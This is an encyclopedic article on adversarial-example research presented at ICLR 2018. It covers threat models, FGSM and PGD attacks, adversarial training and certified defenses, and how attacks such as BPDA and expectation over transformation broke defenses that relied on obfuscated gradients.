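# Adversarial robustness and safety research at ICLR 2018

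## ICLR 2018 and the problem of adversarial examples

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is a yearly conference on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun founded it in 2013. The sixth meeting ran from 30 April to 3 May 2018 at the Vancouver Convention Center. The organizers accepted 337 of 935 submissions, as Han (2018) reported in *ICLR 2018 Kicks Off in Vancouver*. LeCun put attendance at 2,000 and said it had "merely" doubled from the year before because the organizers capped it.

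Under ICLR's *Conference Track* call for papers, submissions and anonymous reviews appeared on OpenReview, a public website where anyone with an account could comment. The conference sent out decisions on 29 January 2018, three months before the meeting, which left outsiders enough time to test what the accepted papers proposed.

A keyword analysis that Han cites put adversarial examples among the hottest topics of the year, but only two of the 23 contributed talks dealt with adversarial robustness. They were given back to back on the morning of 1 May. One was on detecting adversarial examples with a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality, and the other, by Sinha and colleagues, was on a training method that provides a certificate of robustness. None of the three best papers addressed the subject. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Madry, Makelov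 and colleagues (2018), was a poster, although its defense outlasted most other defenses.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, to make a model get it wrong. In the best-known case, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it a gibbon with high confidence. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI blog post by Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and others, argues for treating this as a safety problem. Safety research usually concerned future systems, much more intelligent than people, that might not behave as their designers intended. Adversarial examples showed that simple existing systems already misbehaved in surprising ways, and researchers could start on the problem at once. The post's examples included a printed photograph of a washer that a classifier labelled a safe,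 and a game-playing agent that moved its Pong paddle down when it should have moved it up.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A claim that a model resists adversarial examples means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and which changes to the input the attacker may make. A white-box attacker has the full model and its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most query the model or attack a substitute. Substitutes are useful because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input that fools one network often fools another with the same task. Goodfellow (2018) complained in the keynote lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that papers used "black box" for very different degrees of access.

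For images, researchers usually limit the change with a norm, which measures the size of the difference δ between the altered image and the original. An L-infinity bound ε caps the largest change to any pixel value, so that max |δᵢ| ≤ ε. An L2 bound caps the Euclidean length of δ, √(Σδᵢ²). Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual L-infinity bound for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.031.

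The choice of norm matters because the same L2 budget can allow very different changes. Moving all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74. With that budget, an attacker could instead turn one pixel from black to white and leave the rest of the image alone. Goodfellow advised against L2 for this kind of reason. The lecture shows a 4 and a 9 from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that are only 2.83 apart in L2. Noise of up to 0.3 on every pixel has an L2 length of 4.8, even though a 4 with that noise is still a 4. L-infinity gives the sensible order, with 0.3 for the noise and 1.0 for the pair of digits.

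Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack and threat model. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, so the measured value is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

### Two attacks and a worked example

Training a network means lowering its loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the network with weights θ does worse at giving input x its correct label y. An attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the input so as to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

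x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the full ε, up or down. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Madry and colleagues used, repeats the move with a smaller step α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here Π returns the image to the allowed set after each step. Under an L-infinity bound, it clips each value to within ε of the original.

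One step is often enough to fool an undefended network. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled one network on 89.4% of their altered MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives error rates of 63–69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for bounds from 2/255 to 32/255.

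A linear classifier shows how small changes to many inputs can have a large combined effect. Suppose it computes a score Σwᵢxᵢ from the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative, and every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each shift lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, which is enough to change the class of an image that scored 0.9. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.017. In general, an attack that shifts each of n inputs by ε moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average weight size, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though the L-infinity size of the change stays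 the same.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks fail for the same reason, because their designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. Later evidence counts against this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above is exact for a linear model but is probably only part of the explanation for a deep one.

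### Defenses before 2018

FGSM and PGD both need a useful gradient, so a defense can look strong by making the gradient useless even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking. OpenAI's illustration is a classifier that outputs only "airplane" instead of "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. But the classifier still misclassifies every image it did before. The attacker can train a smooth substitute, find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the original.

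Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, and over the next four years researchers proposed a series of defenses that attacks later defeated. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into the training data, which cut the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but attacks that used more computation still succeeded. Papernot and colleagues then proposed defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the class probabilities produced by a first, smoothing the model in the directions that attackers usually exploit. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it, and OpenAI listed it as a case of accidental gradient masking. Other groups tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly, but in 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such methods. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules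 of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, attributed much of this failure to confusion over whether the attacker or the defender moves first. A detector can learn the statistical signature of inputs from a fixed attack, but an attacker who moves second can design inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector.

### Changes that a small bound leaves out

Some papers at the conference dropped the pixel-by-pixel bound. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, moved pixels around instead of altering their values. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel makes a large L2 difference, but hardly anyone would notice the shift. Their method searches for small displacements of each pixel that fool the classifier while keeping neighboring pixels moving nearly together, so that the image bends smoothly. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained on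 PGD examples with an L-infinity bound of 8/255, the method succeeded 49.19% of the time, compared with 22.8% for FGSM.

The comparison is not exact, because displacements and brightness changes have no common size limit. The human evidence is good but covers different images. In 2,740 side-by-side judgments of ImageNet-style photographs, people picked the altered image as the more realistic one 47% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

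Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched for adversarial examples among the inputs to a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image or sentence. They also trained an inverter, which maps a given image or sentence back to such a list. The attack tries nearby lists until the generator produces something that changes the classifier's answer. It only needs to query the classifier, so it works even on models without gradients. It also works on text, which can't be changed imperceptibly the way pixel values can. In one example, a classifier correctly labeled "The man is walking his dog" as contradicting a sentence about a man grilling. When the attack changed the first sentence to "The person is walking a dog", the classifier labeled it as following from the sentence about grilling.

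In a small pilot study, people found these altered digits more natural than FGSM's 78% of the time. The method does not guarantee that the correct class stays the same. To turn a "church" into a "tower", the generator sharpened roofs and narrowed buildings, and at some point the classifier is correct to call the result a tower. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes preserve the class.

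The third case involves no attacker. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, the subject of a talk on 3 May, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) swapped two neighboring letters in each German word of four or more letters, leaving the first and last letters in place. People read such text with little trouble, but the translation system Nematus fell from 34.22 to 3.39 on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. These are not adversarial examples in the sense above, because nobody chose the swaps to fool the model, but they lie just as far outside an image-style bound. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on artificial typos recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU lost to real spelling errors.

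### Whether the bound describes any real attacker

In July 2018 Gilmer and colleagues asked who would attack under such a rule. They sorted attackers into those who can make only changes that no human could detect, those who can make any change that preserves the content, and those who can submit any input. They then looked for a real product whose attackers needed undetectable changes, and found none. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture, since viewers will put up with it. A malware author writes the whole program and only needs it to still run. Papers on defenses often use the example of an altered stop sign, but a vandal can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

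They also described the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model errs. Many defenses made this easier by lowering accuracy on clean images. They then attacked the MNIST network of Madry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity bound of 0.3. When they altered the background pixels freely but left the digit's strokes alone, robust accuracy was 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six queries.

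Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, dissented on test-set errors in a separate subsection, arguing that for security, the number of errors a model makes matters less than whether an attacker can easily find one, repeat it and use it against other models. FGSM finds such errors with very high probability, even though they occupy zero volume in the space of possible images.

There is also a case for the small bound. Madry and colleagues called robustness to a well-defined class of attackers a "stepping stone" and left better notions of similarity between images to future work. In the lecture, Goodfellow compared the norm bound to the fruit fly in biology, which is simple to study, and said it was not a model of practical security. The bound makes it much easier to score a model on altered images, which requires correct labels, because the original label still applies if the change is small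 enough.

An attacker who can make any content-preserving change can also make tiny ones, so a model that fails at 8/255 also fails against this less restricted attacker. This holds only if both attackers have the same knowledge. A white-box search is little use to someone whom a website bans after the first bad upload. But for a defense claimed to withstand white-box attacks, the small bound is a fair and necessary first test. The 0% result shows that passing it does not guarantee robustness to other attacks. Goodfellow had hoped that whatever solved the toy problem would also solve harder ones. By the middle of 2018, the best results came from training directly against the bound, and they did not carry over to attacks outside it.

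## Adversarial training and certified robustness

Adversarial training attacks a network while it learns and trains it on the altered images. Madry and colleagues wrote the aim as one optimization problem:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x with labels y, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, S contained every change δ with an L-infinity size of at most 8/255. The inner problem (the max) is the attack, which holds the weights θ fixed and finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer problem (the min) is the defense, which chooses weights that keep this highest loss low on average. If the loss is low at the worst allowed change, it is low at all the others too, so a network that solved the problem perfectly would resist every attack within the bound, whatever method produced it.

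In each training step on CIFAR-10, the program took a batch of labeled images and moved each one to a random point within 8/255 of the original. It then ran seven PGD steps of 2/255 each with the weights fixed. It computed the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and adjusted the weights slightly to lower it. Every batch needed new adversarial examples because the ones made against earlier weights might no longer fool the network.

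Robustness depends heavily on the quality of the inner search. When Madry and colleagues trained the same network on single-step FGSM examples instead, it correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM examples but 0.0% of PGD examples. FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that the network overfitted to them.

### What the method assumes

The training step produces a robust network only if the set of allowed perturbations covers the attacks that matter, PGD comes close to solving the inner problem, the gradient at PGD's solution is a good direction for updating the weights, and the network is large enough to fit the altered images.

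Madry and colleagues published their defended MNIST network and invited others to attack it, with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. Their attack instead kept the total size of the pixel changes (the L1 norm) small, which favors large changes to a few pixels. They built the examples on three undefended networks and transferred them to the defended one, which misclassified 99.6% of them. PGD needed a bound of 0.8 to do as well, and its changes were more than twice as large in L2 norm. Sharma and Chen argued from sample images that their changes were much less visible, but they did not test this on people. Their attack, like later ones by Gilmer and colleagues on the same network, exceeded the 0.3 bound, so it does not contradict the claim of robustness within that bound. When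 Sharma and Chen retrained the network with a bound of 0.4, its accuracy on clean digits fell to 11.35%, the same as always answering "1".

A network's loss has many separate peaks within the set of allowed input changes, and each run of PGD climbs only the one nearest its starting point. Madry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of test images. The peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points, but their heights were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much worse changes than PGD, and that a network trained against PGD would resist all such "first-order" attacks.

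This is good evidence about what gradient methods can find, but it is not a proof about the worst case. All 100,000 runs used the same method, and in a space of 3,072 dimensions they could all miss a narrow, isolated peak. Madry and colleagues acknowledged that such peaks might exist. Their abstract changed accordingly, from a guarantee against "any adversary" in an early version to one against "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the version published at ICLR. The conjecture has held up fairly well in practice, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did not break the defense in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018).

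**The gradient.** Changing the weights also changes which δ is worst, so it is not obvious that training on the current worst δ lowers the maximum. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, covers this. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over a compact set of δ, and let the gradient of g with respect to θ exist and be continuous. If a single δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

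In other words, one can treat δ* as fixed when computing the gradient.

Neural networks do not strictly meet these conditions. Common building blocks such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, put kinks in the loss, though Madry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on one. PGD also finds only a local peak of the loss. They argued that the theorem still applies to an attacker confined to the region where that peak is the highest point, but this is a much weaker result than they needed.

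They also extended the result to cases where several δ tie for the maximum, but it can fail there. Take g = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximizer, and the gradient at δ = 1 is 1. A step against that gradient makes θ negative, which raises |θ|. Their experiments provide better support, because the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

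A robust classifier may need a larger network, because separating whole boxes of allowed images takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points. The smallest MNIST network that Madry and colleagues tried learned to classify clean digits, but when they trained it on PGD examples, it gave the same answer for every image. The evidence that size improves robustness is weaker on CIFAR-10. Making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but robust accuracy only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

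Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, offered a better explanation for low accuracy on attacked test images. They argued that the networks have enough capacity but too little training data. Their wide CIFAR-10 network correctly classified almost all its training images even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. They also proved that robustness can require more data in a simple setting with two classes, each a spherical Gaussian in d dimensions. A single example can be enough there for 99% ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy against perturbations of a fixed maximum size grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning algorithm.

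### Results and cost

| | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD examples made on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |
| Strongest white-box PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest attack on MNIST used 100 steps and 20 restarts, and the one on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps. With ordinary training, the same CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images and 3.5% under the 20-step attack. Adversarial training therefore raised accuracy under attack by about 42 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points.

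The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks. Madry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of the three cut off pixel values below some threshold. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a cutoff removes much of a small change, but this doesn't work for photographs. Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a thresholding layer to an otherwise unchanged model gave nearly the best known robustness on MNIST at a bound of 0.1.

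Computation time was a further obstacle. Using seven PGD steps adds seven forward and backward passes through the network to each update, so training takes roughly eight times as long. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and at the usual size of 224 × 224, each image has 49 times as many pixels. Madry and colleagues reported results only for two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

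Another ICLR paper, *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), did train on ImageNet, but aimed mainly to defend against black-box attacks. It showed that training on single-step attacks can cause a network to mask its gradients. Its method therefore took some of the adversarial examples from previously trained networks, whose gradients the new network could not affect. One of the paper's models won the first round of a 2017 black-box contest in which entrants attacked each other's defenses. Madry and colleagues pointed out that white-box PGD still reliably fooled networks of this kind.

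### Replacing the search with a proof

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes a general problem with training against any attack. An attack that fails to find the worst case underestimates the worst-case loss, so training favors weights for which the attack fails, as with the network that scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD. Training on an upper bound on that loss instead moves away from weights for which the bound is loose, because a loose bound overestimates the loss.

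Their bound starts from the margin f(x), the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. An attack succeeds if it makes f positive. For a linear classifier the worst case is exactly f(x) + ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In a network the gradient takes the place of w and varies from point to point, so the bound uses its largest value anywhere in the allowed set:

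f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ε · max‖∇f‖₁

Finding that maximum exactly is still too hard. For a network with one hidden layer, Raghunathan and colleagues made it manageable in two moves:

1. The gradient depends on the input only through the slopes of the hidden units, which lie between 0 and 1. They let each slope take any value in that range, even if no allowed image would produce that combination. What remains is a quadratic problem, similar to a well-known hard problem about cutting graphs in two.
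2. They collected the unknowns in a vector p. The quantity to maximize depends only on the products of its entries, which form the matrix ppᵀ. They then allowed any positive semidefinite matrix (one with no negative eigenvalues) whose diagonal entries are at most 1. This is a semidefinite relaxation, and a computer can solve it reliably.

Each step enlarges the set of possibilities, so the maximum cannot decrease. If the final upper bound is negative for every wrong class, no attack within the allowed limit can change the network's prediction. The calculation depends only on the weights, so it needs to run just once per pair of classes, which took about eight hours in total for an MNIST network. A reformulation made the bound fast enough to compute that it could be lowered during training.

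The resulting network, with 500 hidden units, had a 4.2% error rate on clean digits. At ε = 0.1, PGD raised the error rate to about 16%, and the certificate proved that no attack could raise it above 35%, so the true worst case lies between these two figures.

The guarantee came at a high price. The method handled only one hidden layer, and the bound was a third of the 0.3 that Madry and colleagues used. It also said almost nothing about networks trained in other ways. An adversarially trained network of the same shape did better against PGD, with 11% error, but its certificate was worthless. Raghunathan and colleagues found the same in a comparison with a rival certificate by Wong and Kolter, which uses linear programs:

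| Network trained to lower | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear-program bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-program bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Two papers soon eased both restrictions. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) certified less than 5.8% error for a deeper, convolutional MNIST network at the same ε. In November, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presented a tighter relaxation that applied to any ReLU network and gave useful guarantees for three networks not trained for it.

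Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, kept the inner search but changed the problem so that the search provably succeeds. They proved that finding the worst change is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so no fast method can be expected to work in every case. Instead of a fixed limit, their attacker pays for each change and maximizes

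L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖²

where γ sets the price. If the loss is smooth, there is a limit to how sharply it can curve upward as the image changes. When γ is large enough, the downward curve of the penalty outweighs this everywhere, so the whole expression has a single peak and simple gradient ascent finds it.

The same penalty also gives a guarantee against shifts in the data distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average transport cost of moving probability to turn one into the other. Sinha and colleagues bounded the expected loss on every distribution within distance ρ of the true one. The bound is the sum of γρ, the average penalized loss on the training data, and a statistical error term that shrinks as the dataset grows.

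Sinha and colleagues' method works for deep networks, but its guarantee requires smooth activations instead of ReLUs and a high penalty γ, which limits it to small perturbations. With a low penalty, the method is a heuristic without a guarantee, and in the MNIST experiments it did worse than competing methods against large perturbations. Because the limit on perturbation size is an average, the certificate also doesn't show whether a particular image is safe. Sinha and colleagues acknowledged that the certificate's error term may be too large for security-critical use, and they omitted it when plotting the certificate. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as standard training, about the same as other adversarial training methods.

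### CLEVER: an estimate of a bound

A third ICLR paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), introduced CLEVER, a robustness score that worked on large ImageNet networks. The score is based on a valid bound. If the correct class leads by a margin g, and the length of that margin's gradient never exceeds M in the neighborhood of the image, then no change smaller than g/M can alter the answer. With g = 2 and M = 10, the image is safe against changes of up to 0.2. But nobody can compute M for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it by measuring the gradient at many random points nearby and using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate to the largest value. If the estimate is 5 when M is really 10, the score is 0.4, and there may be adversarial examples at half that distance.

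In April 2018, Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" and gave a counterexample. If a staircase function rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before the image enters an undefended network, the image hardly changes and the network is as easy to fool as before. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, but replacing the jumps with very steep ramps satisfies the theory and has almost the same effect. Goodfellow also warned that rounding errors in a computer can flatten gradients by accident, with nothing to alert the user.

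The CLEVER team replied in October with *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), writing that the score is a white-box tool for a network's own designers, who know about any staircase and can skip over it when computing gradients. They tested this on an ImageNet network with two kinds of input rounding. For the easiest target class, the average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 and 0.115 with it, so the rounding no longer inflated the result. This answers the staircase example but not the general objection, because the correction works only for masking that the user knows about and the score is still an estimate that can be too high. The certificate of Raghunathan and colleagues can't overstate robustness, although it can be too loose to be useful.

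### Robust and certified accuracy in 2026

Researchers now usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs two versions of PGD that need no manual tuning and two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks published models by this measure and also accepts lower scores from attacks adapted to a particular model.

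*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best AutoAttack score of 75.28% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images. The 2018 network of Madry and colleagues got 45.8% under 20-step PGD and would probably score slightly lower under AutoAttack, so the gain is around 30 points. Much of it seems to come from more training data, as Schmidt and colleagues had suggested. Several models near the top of RobustBench trained on 20 million or more synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set. Robustness is now achievable on ImageNet too, with a best result of 62.12% at 4/255. Progress may have slowed, since the newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary CIFAR-10 models, which reach 99.5%.

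The 75.28% figure is probably slightly too high, because it belongs to a model that uses a technique called MeanSparse, and an adapted attack cut a related MeanSparse model's accuracy from 72.08% to 68.94%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model, by Bartoldson and colleagues, as first on RobustBench.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the network's answer. For any given network, it can't exceed accuracy under AutoAttack, and it lags well behind the best scores on the leaderboard, partly because certified networks are smaller. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) used a network with 7 layers, while the model by Bartoldson and colleagues has 94. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that the leading certified methods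 at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 build networks whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. That paper compares its gains for ordinary ReLU networks with earlier work at 2/255, a quarter of the usual bound.

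## Defenses that obfuscated gradients, and how they were broken

A network can learn to mask its gradients, as networks trained on single-step attacks tend to do. Other defenses have the masking built into their design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this second kind "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and found it in seven of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses they examined.

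Defenses can obfuscate gradients in three ways. Telling them apart helps an attacker, because a defense's design shows where the gradient fails and suggests how to repair it. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defense includes a step with no derivative. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defense makes random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation that make the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

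The three researchers assumed a white-box attacker who also knew how the defense worked, including the probabilities behind any random choice but not its outcome. They tested each defense under the threat model its authors had chosen, so a successful attack contradicted the authors' own claim. This was not true of the attacks on Madry and colleagues' MNIST network that exceeded its perturbation bound.

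### Shattered gradients

Thermometer encoding grew out of Goodfellow's view that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones to help the network respond less linearly to brightness. With ten levels, entry k of the row is 1 if the pixel value is above k/10 and 0 otherwise, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Ordinary gradient attacks don't work on this code, so the team adapted PGD to it and trained the network against the adapted attack. They reported raising the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

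If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.66 to 0.67, its code is still 1111110000, so the network's output does not change and the slope of the loss is exactly zero. The slope is also zero at 0.68, even though adding 8/255 would take the pixel to 0.711 and change its code to 1111111000. The attacker might need that change but cannot find it from the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which calculates the network's output, and a backward pass, which multiplies the slopes of the layers together. BPDA runs the forward pass through the real defense. On the backward pass only, it replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth function that resembles it. For a ten-level thermometer code, the stand-in for entry k is

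τ̂ₖ(x) = min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

For a pixel value of 0.68, the smooth function's first six entries are 0.58, 0.48, 0.38, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.08, and the last four are 0. Rounding every entry up gives the true code. The paper has "floor" here, but rounding down would give all zeros. The first six entries now have a slope of 1, so the attacker can add up how fast the loss rises with each of them and move the pixel accordingly. This estimate is crude because it ignores the seventh entry, which is the next to change if the pixel gets brighter, but it is good enough over many steps. Using the smooth function on the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective, because the attacker was then attacking a different network from the real one.

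BPDA cut the accuracy of a thermometer network without adversarial training to 1% at a bound of 0.015, and to 0% at 0.031. With adversarial training, accuracy at 0.031 fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without the encoding. Adding the encoding had made the network less robust, apparently because it had trained against a weak attack. Buckman and colleagues' own results suggested this weakness, since adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack, which had far more information, left it at about 80%. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) later also used substitute models to attack thermometer encoding.

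Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to clean the image before classifying it. They tested cropping and rescaling, JPEG compression and reducing the number of color levels, and added two methods. Total variance minimization drops pixels at random and rebuilds the image with as little fine-scale variation as possible, which tends to remove small perturbations. Image quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. The best transformations kept accuracy above 60% on ImageNet under the strongest attack the team tried. They credited much of this to the attacker not knowing the random choices made at test time.

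For defenses like these, BPDA has an especially simple form. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

∇ₓf(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the original. This was enough to break JPEG compression and the reduced color levels. The random transformations also required an averaging technique, described below. Against the strongest transformation, at the smallest bound Guo and colleagues had considered, the attack made the classifier assign every image to a target class chosen at random. Guo and colleagues replied that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works. That is plausible, but it applies only to a less informed attacker.

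The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector, the subject of one of the two robustness talks, also had shattered gradients. LID compares an input's distances rᵢ to its k nearest neighbors in a batch of clean examples, measured inside the network:

LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ/rₖ) )⁻¹

If the neighbors are all about equally far away, the logarithms are close to zero and LID is large. Ma and colleagues found large LID values for adversarial examples from existing attacks and trained a classifier to detect them. They also tried an attack designed to fool the network while lowering the LID score, but it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues explained that the set of nearest neighbors changes as the attack changes the image, so the gradient computed from the current neighbors points the wrong way.

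Their own attack ignored LID and produced adversarial examples that the original classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Ma and colleagues stressed that they had meant LID only as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. That is a fair objection to calling LID a defense, but the result also casts doubt on LID as a general property of adversarial examples.

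### Random choices

Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero each time it classifies an image, with odds that depend on each value's size, and scales up the rest. The randomness is meant to prevent an attacker from tailoring a change in the image to the network. Dhillon and colleagues tested the defense only against attacks that took a single gradient step.

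Xie and colleagues applied the randomness to the image instead. Their defense enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then pads it with zeros to 331 × 331, placing the image at a random position within the padding. That allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. In their strongest test, they attacked a small fixed set of combinations at once, and the classifier was still right on 32.8% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. They considered an attack on many more combinations "computationally impossible".

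Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes such an attack practical. Instead of fooling the classifier f under one random transformation t, the attacker optimizes its average output over all of them, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

At each step, the attacker needs only to draw a few of the 12,528 combinations at random, average their gradients and adjust the image. Each step uses new draws, so the changes can't overfit to a fixed set, as they did in Xie and colleagues' test.

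Athalye and colleagues broke activation pruning by averaging ten gradients per step, after fixing a numerical error caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. Accuracy fell to 9% at a perturbation bound of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. With random resizing, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. Because an attack on a randomized defense could succeed by chance, they also tested a stricter rule that counted an attack only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten. Under that rule, accuracy was still 0.0% with resizing and below 10% with pruning.

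### Long chains of computation

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, is based on the idea that adversarial examples are improbable images, even when they look normal to people. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of each pixel value given the previous ones, to move the input toward a more probable image within the allowed bound. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031. They thought attacking the whole system was impractical because it would require computing gradients through the entire purification process.

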